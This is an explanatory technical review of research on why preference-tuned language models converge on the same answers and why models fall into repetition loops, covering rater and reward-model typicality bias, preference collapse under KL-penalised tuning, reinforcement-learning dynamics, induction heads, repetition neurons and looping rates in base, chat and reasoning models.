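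To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the answer with the higher per-token probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, both with an uncertainty of 0.07.

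An effect of 0.57 is moderate under the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in reward into the chance that a rater prefers one answer. If one answer's tokens are typically 2.7 times as probable as the other's, raters should prefer it about 64% of the time. A more ordinary difference in probability would give it a much smaller advantage.

This is evidence that raters favor predictable text, but it doesn't show why. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or grammar, and a base model may well assign the better-written one a higher probability. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect differences in quality that the correctness rating didn't capture.

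The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. If β is 0.05 on the same reward scale, the exponent is about 1.1, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 12.4.

| Answer length | β = 0.05 | β = 0.001 |
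|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 2.1 | 58 |
| 100 tokens | 1.1 | 6.7 |

The table gives the exponent after this correction. With a moderate penalty, the measured bias would noticeably sharpen the distribution over short jokes but hardly affect the one over long answers. With a very weak penalty, it could sharpen both severely. The reference is usually the SFT model, while the base model's probabilities define familiarity, so the bias would favor answers that are typical for the base model, adding to whatever narrowing SFT had already caused.

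The HelpSteer analysis establishes a typicality bias in the ratings, but the link from that bias to collapse is derived mathematically. One can accept the algebra and still doubt that the bias is a main cause of collapse. The direct test would be to train two models on preferences that differ only in this bias and compare how varied their answers are.

### Reward models and model judges

Olmo 3's preference pairs didn't come from human raters, but model judges seem to have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which judges preferred text they found easy to predict, no matter who wrote it, which made them appear to prefer their own writing.

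Preference tuning could in principle create a feedback loop, in which tuning makes a model's writing more predictable and the tuned model, used as a judge, then favours predictable writing even more strongly. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges.

Reward models are usually adapted from language models and may inherit their preferences. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model tends to rank text from its own base model a little higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for differences in training data. If a developer builds the reward model and the assistant from the same base, the reward model could favour what the assistant was already likely to write.

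*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for a related bias, in which a reward model's scores rise with a text's probability under one language model relative to several others. It suggests that reward models trained on popular preference datasets may reward the recognizable styles of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Comparing models removes the effect of a text being probable under all of them, so the test detects a preference for one model's style and not for typical text in general.

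### One reward for people who disagree

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that when people disagree, the KL-penalized objective doesn't reproduce the proportions of their preferences. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a minority's preference practically disappears.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The odds for A are 1.5 to 1, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. Ideal tuning raises the odds to the power 1/β, so a β of 0.05 makes them 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Answer B would then appear about once in 3,300 attempts, even though 40% of people prefer it. A β of 1 would keep the 60:40 split in this example, but not if the reference model gave the two answers different probabilities.

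Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one under which the optimal model gives answers in proportion to people's preferences. Whether an assistant should do this is less clear. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, each user gets one answer, and the model can't tell which group the user belongs to. Always giving A satisfies 60% of users, while giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. This is a version of Christiano's argument that an assistant should give its best answer every time. However, always giving A disappoints the same 40% of people every time, and anyone studying the model's answers would see no sign that some people prefer B.

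A single reward can also be highest for an answer that is nobody's favorite. Suppose half the raters give joke A a score of 1 and joke B a score of 0, the other half do the opposite, and everyone gives a bland joke 0.6. If the reward is the average rating, A and B get 0.5 and the bland joke gets 0.6. With a β of 0.05 and a reference model that gives the three jokes equal probability, an ideally tuned model tells the bland joke 79% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2024 that one reward model is inadequate for preferences as diverse as people's, and Zhang and colleagues cite this argument as an explanation for mode collapse.

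Collecting more preferences would not solve either problem because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, both effects are properties of the population of raters. But these explanations of collapse are still mainly derivations of what an ideal learner would do with divided preferences. They don't establish how much of the sameness in an actual assistant's stories comes from disagreement among its raters.

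### How training reaches a single answer

The experiment with 1 and 2 ended with more collapse than its optimum has, which suggests that the course of training also matters. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning amplifies whatever a model already does most. A model learns only from the answers it samples, so a common answer gets more updates than an equally good but rare one.

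They analyze a simplified learner that chooses directly among complete answers. Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$, and let its advantage $a_i$ be its reward minus the model's current average reward. If training maximizes the average reward, with continuous and noise-free updates, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose the first two of the three answers are correct, with a reward of 1, and the third is wrong, with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying each answer's probability by its advantage gives an update of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the first and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the second. The first answer's probability therefore rises faster, its update grows, and the gap between the two widens further.

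Solving the equation for this example puts the two correct answers at about 78% and 21% by the time the wrong answer has fallen to about 1%. Removing the wrong answer while preserving their odds relative to each other would have given 62.5% and 37.5%. Continuing the training indefinitely would push the first answer toward 100%.

Sinha and colleagues go too far when they say that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. If all three answers in their example were correct, every advantage would be zero and nothing would change, so the process needs at least one worse answer to keep going. They also say that the equation holds regardless of any KL penalty, but the penalty adds a pull toward the reference model. If training continued to the optimum, this pull would return the two correct answers to their original odds relative to each other. With a very small β, though, it may be too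 weak to matter during a normal training run.

This could explain the 1-or-2 experiment. A model that hasn't yet learned the required format produces many badly formatted answers that get low rewards, so the correctly formatted ones have a positive advantage. The probability of whichever number is more common at that point then grows faster. Random variation in the samples could make 2 the more common answer in a few runs.

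Sinha and colleagues tested their account on grids with several equally good destinations. On a two-dimensional grid, a learner trained with the standard method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), went to one destination in most of its attempts, even with an entropy bonus. When they divided each reward by the frequency of its outcome, which removes the advantage of common outcomes, the learner visited all the destinations. On a four-dimensional grid, this correction helped much less, reducing the distance from the ideal distribution by about 30%.

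This is direct evidence for the mechanism in a small problem. A language model is more complicated because all its answers depend on the same weights, so training on one joke changes the probabilities of others. Olmo 3's Think version also lost almost no further variety during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, although it had little variety left when that stage began.

An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, made a similar argument using the wedding parties example. A model chooses between the words "wedding", which gets a reward of 1, and "party", which gets 0.5. Each time it tries "party", its estimate of the usual reward falls, so the reward for "wedding" exceeds the estimate the next time, and the word becomes more likely again. The probability of "wedding" starts at 50%, rises to 73%, 82% and 88%, and keeps rising towards 100%.

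Commenters objected that this depends on the example's crude way of estimating the usual reward, and that reinforcement learning is meant to learn the best option. One pointed out that nobody would want a model to keep some probability of murder for the sake of variety. In a footnote, the post's main author says that he blamed RLHF for mode collapse when he wrote the post but has since come to think it is less responsible.

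### Planning a long answer

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained to accomplish things has to make its own future text predictable. Their explanation doesn't depend on raters or on the details of the objective. A base model samples from all the ways a document might continue, and one incoherent token can send the rest of the document off course. If each token has a 1% chance of being a serious mistake, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of containing none. A model can reduce this risk by steering toward passages it can continue reliably.

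To look for passages that recur across answers, researchers gave 80 short prompts to a base version of Llama 2 and to a version tuned with RLHF, and sampled 100 answers to each prompt from each model. They sampled the tuned model with more randomness so that both models' answers had similar n-gram variety. On average, the most common string of ten words or word pieces still appeared in 60% of the tuned model's answers to a prompt, and a quarter of the answers shared a string of 25, about the length of a sentence.

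They then lined up the answers with a program biologists use to compare genetic sequences, and found what they call anchor spans, stretches of at least 30 characters that appear in the same place in at least 20% of the answers. When the tuned model explained gene editing, for example, the same spans recurred in the same order with different text between them, like the headings of a shared outline. The base model's answers lacked this structure. The overlap was greatest at the beginning and end, so answers that diverged in the middle tended to become similar again.

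On its own writing, the tuned model also gave its top choice for the next token an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base model. On text written by people, the two models were about equally uncertain. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that the tuned model stays within a region of text where it can predict what comes next.

Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal activity. It predicted tokens up to three places beyond the next one more accurately for the tuned model than for the base model. This may indicate planning, but they acknowledge that predictable text is easier to anticipate whether or not the model plans.

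The experiments give good evidence for shared outlines and high confidence, but much weaker evidence that the need to plan causes them. They compared base models with finished assistants, so SFT could have produced some of the anchor spans. The argument also explains only why a model should be able to predict where one answer is going. A model that picks evenly among 1,000 jokes can predict the rest of each answer after one token, yet it still gives different users different jokes. To explain why every answer follows the same outline, Li and colleagues have to add that a model in training will return to an outline that has already received a high reward, because trying a new one is riskier. They argue for this claim about how reinforcement learning explores, but don't test it.

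## Why does a model get stuck repeating the same text?

A loop can form without any reward, whereas explanations of across-sample collapse mostly depend on what training rewards. Everything a model writes becomes part of the context for its next prediction, so a sentence that has appeared once becomes more likely to appear again, and each copy makes another more likely.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, print an example in which a model continued an article about a lunar crater under greedy decoding. After a sentence about the crater's age, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then repeated it again and again. The feedback works in steps:

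1. The model writes the sentence once, because it is a likely thing to find in an article about a crater.
2. The next sentence opens with "The South", which is also likely. The context now contains an earlier "The South" followed by "Crater is located", so the probability of those words rises.
3. The model completes a second copy, and the context now contains two examples of the same continuation.
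4. The words become more probable still, and the model writes a third copy.

Whether the model ever leaves the loop depends on how fast the probability of repeating the text rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of breaking off during the first copy. If that chance stays at 10% for every copy, only about three runs in 100,000 will reach 100 copies. If it halves with each copy, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, about 81% of runs will never break off.

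### Why the most probable text is repetitive

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured how often generated texts get stuck under different ways of choosing tokens. They gave the openings of web documents to GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model with about 760 million parameters, and had it continue each one for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as stuck if it ended with at least three repetitions of the same phrase.

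| Source of the text | Texts stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling at a temperature of 1 | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Top-p sampling, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Beam search looks for the text with the highest total probability by keeping several partial texts at each step. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability the model gives each token. A perplexity of 1.5 corresponds to about 67% per token, and the human texts' 12.4 to about 8%.

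These figures explain why a search for probable text ends in loops. If every token in a loop has a probability of 0.99, the next 100 tokens have a combined probability of about 0.37. An informative passage of 100 tokens at 0.08 each has a combined probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁰, so any single informative passage is far less probable than the loop. Ordinary sampling still rarely produces a loop, because there are so many more informative passages that together they hold most of the probability.

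Holtzman and colleagues found that human texts were much less probable under the model than the looping texts that greedy decoding and beam search produced. They therefore argue that these methods are not just missing better texts with even higher probabilities. They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing is never the most predictable writing. If so, a larger model trained in the same way would be unlikely to solve the problem.

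They also found this feedback in the vast majority of phrases they tested. The probability of a phrase rose with each repetition, whatever the phrase's length and whether it came from human text or was randomly sampled.

### The effect of each copy

Xu and colleagues measured this effect in a 750-million-parameter model that they trained on over 100 million words of Wikipedia articles, using only next-token prediction. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, pasted each one into the context up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

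In all three groups, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability rose as the researchers added copies, then levelled off. Even in a meaningless string that began "fría backed rounds Manganiello", the probability of "rounds" climbed almost steadily with the number of copies.

Sentences that were more probable to begin with gained probability faster as they were repeated, and reached a higher maximum. Greedy decoding is therefore prone to loops, both because it writes highly probable sentences, which are the easiest to repeat, and because it never picks the less likely token that could end the repetition.

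The researchers supplied the copies in this experiment. In the crater example, the model wrote the loop itself, and the probability of "located" also rose from copy to copy.

To test whether the rising probability causes loops, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model so that a sentence became less probable each time it recurred. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, which supports their explanation. But two other training methods also reduced the share, to between 5% and 8%, even though the probability of a repeated sentence still rose with every copy, so making the first repetition less likely also helps. Much of the shorter repetition remained in the fine-tuned model, which still repeated 22% of its four-word strings, compared with 1.1% in human text.

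Self-reinforcement can also keep a loop going when tokens are sampled. Once every token in a repeated sentence has a probability of at least 0.95, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 can only choose those tokens, so the loop continues as it would under greedy decoding. A temperature below 1 can make this happen sooner. The looping Gemma 4 models ran with a top-p threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.7.

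### What the training data teaches

Only about 0.02% of consecutive sentences in the Wikipedia articles are repeats, so it's not obvious where a model would learn to repeat a sentence indefinitely.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace looping to the ordinary, useful repetition found in text. An article about army uniforms has to repeat "generals", "rows" and "buttons", and a model that copies such words from the context will predict the text better. Given an opening from such an article, a GPT-2 model using greedy decoding repeated "the Army" and "the Army's role in the conflict" until the text no longer made sense.

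To test whether repetitive training data makes a model repeat itself, researchers sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how many of their two-word strings were repeats. They then divided each sorted dataset into six equal parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

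Sorting the texts could also have separated them by subject or style. A second experiment avoids this problem by using the same texts throughout. During training, the researchers randomly hid repeated strings from the part of the network that draws on earlier words, so the model couldn't use them for its predictions. This substantially reduced repetition in the text the model generated.

The effect persisted in larger models. In OPT, a family of base models, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters. Further increases helped less, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different sets of instructions and answers.

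| Llama 2 fine-tuned on | Repetition in the training data | Repetition in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 48% |
| Alpaca, a general set of instructions | 5.5% | 15% |
| Instructions built from Wikipedia text | 10.3% | 54% |

The figures show the share of two-word strings that are repeats. Training on instructions didn't reduce repetition when the examples were repetitive. However, the two sets also differ in ways other than repetition, so this is weaker evidence than a test that hides repeated words from an otherwise identical model.

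*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that a model's predictions favor recent words even when it isn't looping. The model's predicted next word had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. Some of this gap is harmless, because a model's top prediction is usually a common word, and common words are likely to have appeared recently.

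A few looping documents in the training data may be enough to make repetition reinforce itself. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to find routes through a graph. At a junction, the model could move forward or go back to the start. In one version, one training example in 1,000 went back and forth between the same two points. As that model went back repeatedly, its probability of going back again rose toward 1. Without the looping examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

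Even a perfect predictor would behave this way. Suppose one document in 1,000 repeats the same line forever, while in all the others the next line is a repeat with a probability of 0.3. After $n$ repetitions, the chance that the document is one of the endless ones is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.3^{n}}$$

The probability of another repetition combines both kinds of document:

| Repetitions so far | Chance of an endless document | Probability of another repetition |
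|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 4% | 33% |
| 5 | 29% | 50% |
| 7 | 82% | 87% |
| 10 | 99% | 99.6% |

This inference is sensible for text that someone else wrote, but a model applies it to its own output, where the first few repetitions may have been accidents. Pipis and colleagues suggest that real models could learn the same bias from the few heavily repetitive texts in their pretraining data.

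### Loops in base models

Preference tuning did not contribute to these results. GPT-2 Large, OPT, Xu and colleagues' model, and Llama 2 before its fine-tuning had learned only to predict the next token.

More recent base models loop as well. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, wrote 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of decimal places or solving a logical paradox. Three base models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 families looped on 16% to 22% of them. Most of these loops were repeating digits, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a base model would loop in a story.

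### Copying inside the network

Repetition of the random-token strings is harder to explain, because the model had almost certainly never seen "fría backed rounds Manganiello" before and so couldn't have learned that this particular text tends to recur. It must have learned a more general way of copying earlier text.

These language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to earlier positions and draws information from them in proportion to those weights. The feed-forward layers then process each position separately, using many small units called neurons.

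An induction head is an attention head that copies earlier text. When the text ends in "The South", it attends to the token that followed an earlier "South", in this case "Crater", and raises the probability of "Crater" coming next. It can find this token because a head in an earlier layer adds information to each position about the token before it. The position of "Crater" then contains the information that "South" came before it, which the induction head can match with the current token.

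This works for any sequence, even a meaningless one, because the head needs only a match. It normally helps a model reuse an unfamiliar name or continue a pattern from the prompt. It could also explain why each repetition strengthens the next. Ten identical copies give the head ten matches followed by the same token, whereas matches in ordinary text are often followed by different tokens.

Lazaridis and colleagues mention several studies of these mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads as a copying mechanism in 2022, and McDougall and colleagues isolated a head that suppresses copying in 2023. A network can therefore contain both kinds of component. In 2025, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui reduced repetition by switching off components in selected layers, while preserving the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

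These components include repetition neurons, which Hiraoka and Inui described in *Repetition Neurons* (2024). To test whether these neurons can cause repetition, the researchers took 100 texts without repetition for each of several models and forced the neurons to be active from the 51st generated token onward. The models then repeated themselves more often than when the researchers activated randomly chosen neurons. Hiraoka and Inui think the repetition neurons encourage copying from earlier output rather than favoring words that are easy to repeat.

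However, activating random neurons also produced many repetitive texts. The researchers suggest that an unstable internal state also contributes to repetition. If so, almost any strong disturbance could push a network into a loop, and a neuron that triggers loops need not be specialized for repetition.

### Attention during a loop

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes long loops to attention heads that lock onto a short stretch of recent text. Once that stretch consists of repeated text, the heads keep drawing on the same information and the model keeps writing the same tokens.

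Their theoretical argument that this state is stable starts from how many models encode position. When an attention head compares two positions, the result depends on the distance between them, not on where they are in the text. Suppose a model repeats a ten-token sentence. Ten tokens later, the current token, the recent tokens and the distances between them are all the same. The head therefore computes nearly the same attention weights as before, which leads to nearly the same output.

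The paper also lists the KV cache, which stores the results of processing earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them, as a cause of loops. A complete cache can't be a separate cause, because it holds the same numbers the model would otherwise recompute. A cache with limited space could contribute, because some programs save space by keeping the tokens that have received the most attention. During a loop, those are likely to be the repeated tokens, so the program may discard the varied text that could have led the model out of the loop.

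The experiments support this only weakly. The researchers gave two small models two types of prompt designed to cause loops. The first type asked for structured data, and the second told the model to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly. With a complete cache, both models looped every time on the first type, so a limited cache could not raise the rate. On the second type, keeping the most-attended tokens raised the loop rate from 94% to nearly 100% for one model and from 95% to 100% for the other. But selecting tokens by position also raised it, to 97% and 98%, so losing context of any kind may be part of the cause.

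There is better evidence that recent copies sustain a loop. When LoopGuard detected a loop and removed the repeated stretch from the cache, along with much of the older context, loop rates fell below 3%.

Duan and colleagues measured attention directly in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that it concentrated on the very first tokens and roughly the last 128. As a loop continued, the repeated tokens among those recent ones received more and more attention, while the entropy of the next-token distribution fell toward zero. The model's internal activity at matching points in successive copies also became almost identical. This similarity is partly expected because the current token and the text just before it are the same in every copy.

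### Editing neurons in Gemma 4

If particular neurons sustain a loop, changing them should stop it. Lazaridis and colleagues tested this on four Gemma 4 models, using the long factual lists that had produced tight loops of exact phrases and soft loops such as the repeated "Volans".

They first recorded a looping answer from each model. They then switched off the attention or feed-forward part of one layer at a time and measured how the probability of the loop's next token changed. In the three models with ordinary feed-forward layers, they ranked the neurons in promising layers by an estimate of how much each one raised or lowered that probability. Finally, they silenced neurons, strengthened them or reversed their effect, and tested these edits on complete answers. The fourth model, 26B, sends each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts, so they looked for experts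 that it used more during loops.

To choose the edits, they ran eight list prompts with eight random seeds each, with the reasoning mode on and off, for a total of 128 answers per model. They then tested the chosen edits on 96 more answers, using new seeds, reworded versions of four of the prompts, and two new lists.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 answers used to choose it | Loops in 96 new answers |
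|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

In the new answers, the edits worked most clearly for E4B and 31B, so success didn't simply depend on model size. The change for 26B was too small to distinguish from chance. The models looped only on the reworded prompts and never on the two new lists, even without the edits, so the experiment can't show whether the edits would prevent loops on other tasks.

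Reversing the effect of a single neuron in E2B reduced the loops from 13 to 0 in the answers used to find that neuron, but only from 6 to 4 in a second set, where the edit stopped five loops and caused three new ones. It also made the model less likely to finish an answer before the length limit. Editing a second neuron as well worked better against loops, but the model then left out more of the items on some lists.

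The control results make it doubtful that the researchers found a dedicated loop circuit. For each model, they compared their chosen edit with five random edits of the same size in the same layers. The chosen edit worked better than all five for E4B, for E2B with reasoning off and for 31B with reasoning on, but not for 26B or for E2B with reasoning on.

The ranking of neurons also changed from one looping answer to the next. Even when two loops came from the same prompt, their top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. Silencing the three highest-ranked neurons in one layer of E2B left four loops, each stuck on a different constellation, which suggests other neurons could take over.

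In E2B, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest influence on the next repeated token, but the most effective edits were in layers 10 and 12. The component that produces the next "Volans" may therefore differ from the one that starts the loop.

Preventing exact repetition doesn't give a model the fact it is missing. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed answers of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the edits still reduced loops in the two small models, but the larger models often moved from exact repetition to doom looping, in which they endlessly corrected themselves about facts they couldn't recall.

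## Do tuned models loop less or more than base models?

Chat models, which answer without a long chain of thought, rarely loop on most tasks. The most direct comparison suggests they repeat whole sentences less often than base models. Reasoning models repeat sentences much more often than either. The tuned models all went through several kinds of training, and no study has isolated how much of the difference comes from preference tuning.

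### Base models and chat models

Duan and colleagues gave their 700 loop-prone problems to the base version of Gemma 2 27B and to the version Google tuned to follow instructions. They counted number loops, in which a group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, and statement loops, in which one or more whole sentences repeat.

| Temperature | Number loops, base → tuned | Statement loops, base → tuned |
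|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.6% → 15.1% | 8.3% → 0% |
| 0.6 | 13.5% → 25.0% | 2.1% → 0% |
| 1 | 9.1% → 5.7% | 6.0% → 0% |

The tuned version never produced a statement loop, while the base version did so at every temperature. Number loops show no consistent pattern.

The number loops are also harder to interpret, because some of them may be correct answers. One sample problem in the paper asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point. If a model writes each digit as a separate token, the test would count this answer as a loop.

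One pair of models is too little evidence for a general rule, and other base models had few statement loops for tuning to remove. At a temperature of 0.6, two Qwen3 base models produced such loops on 0.2% and 1.7% of the problems, while four chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families produced them on 0% to 2.9%. The open models ran with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already in the text, so all these rates are probably lower than they would be without it.

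Pipis and colleagues tested four chat models on competition mathematics with greedy decoding. Phi-4 and a Qwen2.5 model tuned for mathematics looped very little, while Llama 3.1 8B and a small general-purpose Qwen2.5 model looped more. The mathematics model had less room to loop because it could write only 3,000 tokens, compared with 30,000 for the reasoning models in the same study.

Chat models can still loop badly on some prompts, as the small Gemma 4 model did when asked about the 88 constellations with its reasoning mode off. The effect of tuning on looping also depends on how repetitive the training examples are, as Li and colleagues found with Llama 2.

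### Looping returns in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. Most of the models were distilled, meaning that a smaller "student" model learned by SFT to imitate chains of thought from a larger "teacher". The table shows how often each model looped under greedy decoding.

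| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 76% |
| Same, 7B | 49% |
| Same, 32B | 37% |
| Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Greedy responses to the same problem should be almost identical, so these percentages depend more on the 60 problems than on the 1,200 responses. The differences are still large. Within each family of students, the smaller models looped more, and the reasoning models looped more than the corresponding chat models.

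OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30% of its responses, while its teacher loops in about 4%. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities exactly, it would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore trace much of the looping to errors in what the student learned. Some error was probably unavoidable, because the student is much smaller than its teacher.

Models usually looped more on harder problems. For each model, the researchers picked the five easiest and five hardest problems from each of four exam papers, based on the model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", and this happened more often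 on problems they could solve.

Looping fell as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at higher temperatures. This matters for everyday use because most developers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops. Duan and colleagues found far fewer loops on the 2025 AIME problems at a temperature of 0.6 with their repetition penalty. The 32B distilled Qwen model looped on two problems in 30. They also used a different test for loops, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable.

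On their own problems, Duan and colleagues could compare base models with reasoning models from the same family.

| Model and temperature | Number loops, base → reasoning | Statement loops, base → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B at 0.1 | 38.9% → 25.3% | 3.4% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B at 0.6 | 20.6% → 18.9% | 1.7% → 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B at 0.1 | 36.3% → 29.6% | 0.9% → 7.1% |
| Qwen3-14B at 0.6 | 20.6% → 22.0% | 0.2% → 5.4% |

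The reasoning versions produced more statement loops in every case, but usually fewer number loops. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen3-8B looped less overall than its base model (36% compared with 42%). So whether reasoning training increases looping can depend on which kind of loop is counted.

The same split appeared when the researchers ran six commercial services with and without a thinking mode. With thinking on, statement loops were more common in all six services, and number loops were less common in five. Some differences were tiny. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of statement loops rose from zero to 0.3%, or about two problems in 700.

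Turning on reasoning also affected the Gemma 4 models unevenly. Lazaridis and colleagues collected 64 answers to their factual list prompts in each mode. The largest model, 31B, looped in one answer with reasoning off and in 13 with it on. The two smallest models looped in slightly fewer answers with reasoning on.

In the study by Duan and colleagues, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 5.4% to 4.3% as Qwen3 grew from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, while number loops rose from 18.9% to 22.0% to 26.4%. The total combines these opposite trends, and Duan and colleagues report no significant relationship between model size and looping. This appears to conflict with the study by Pipis and colleagues, but the statement loops agree with the pattern found there.

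### When going back is easier than going forward

The examples used to train a reasoning model often return to earlier text to restate the problem, check a result or start over. This is useful, but it also gives the model something easy to do when it can't find the next step. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion and demonstrated it with the graph task they had used to study the effect of looping examples.

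Each training example is a walk through a graph with a start point, a junction, and five paths leading away from the junction, one of which ends at the goal. At each point, the walk moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3.

Returning to the start point is easy to learn because the prompt names it. Choosing a path at the junction is harder, since the student would have to trace the right path back from the goal before taking its first step. If it can't distinguish the five paths, it gets the lowest cross-entropy by dividing the 0.7 probability equally among them.

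| Choice at the junction | Probability in the training walks | Probability for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Correct path | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Each of the four wrong paths | 0 | 0.14 |
| Back to the start | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The student has learned the correct probability of going back, 0.30. But this is now higher than the probability of any single path, so greedy decoding returns to the start on every visit and never takes a path. This happens whenever there are at least three equally likely paths, because each of $n$ paths gets a probability of 0.7/$n$.

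If the student has no memory of earlier visits, it goes back less often at higher temperatures: 90% of the time at 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. The chance of ten returns in a row falls from about 35% at 0.2 to less than one in 100,000 at 1.

Real transformers have access to the earlier steps, so Pipis and colleagues trained one with about 85 million parameters. Under greedy decoding, it often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, while picking one path at random would succeed in 20%.

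Higher temperatures reduced the looping but did not teach the model which path was right, and accuracy rose only to about 20%. After going back, the training walks always took the same path again, so the model learned to retry its first choice. Adding training walks that sometimes explored wrong paths raised accuracy to 72% at a temperature of 1, but the model's walks still averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

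The model hardly looped in graphs with shorter paths, where it learned to choose correctly. This matches the lower rate of looping on easy AIME problems. The mechanism could also explain why small models loop more, since there may be more next steps that they can't tell apart. By the same mechanism, chat models would loop less because their training examples contain fewer moves that go back.

In the letter-pair puzzle, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a word, which is the kind of easy step the graph model took. But nobody has listed all the possible next steps in a real chain of thought and measured their probabilities, so the comparison is still an analogy with some supporting evidence.

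### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when no step is especially hard. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each one took any of the five paths with equal probability, followed it to its end, and returned to the start if it was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2, but the trained model gave some paths slightly more and others slightly less.

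These errors persisted from one visit to the next. Under greedy decoding, the model's most probable choice at the junction was the same on consecutive visits 80% of the time, and its second most probable choice was the same 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never selects the second choice, so the model had a lasting bias in its probabilities and wasn't only copying its previous move.

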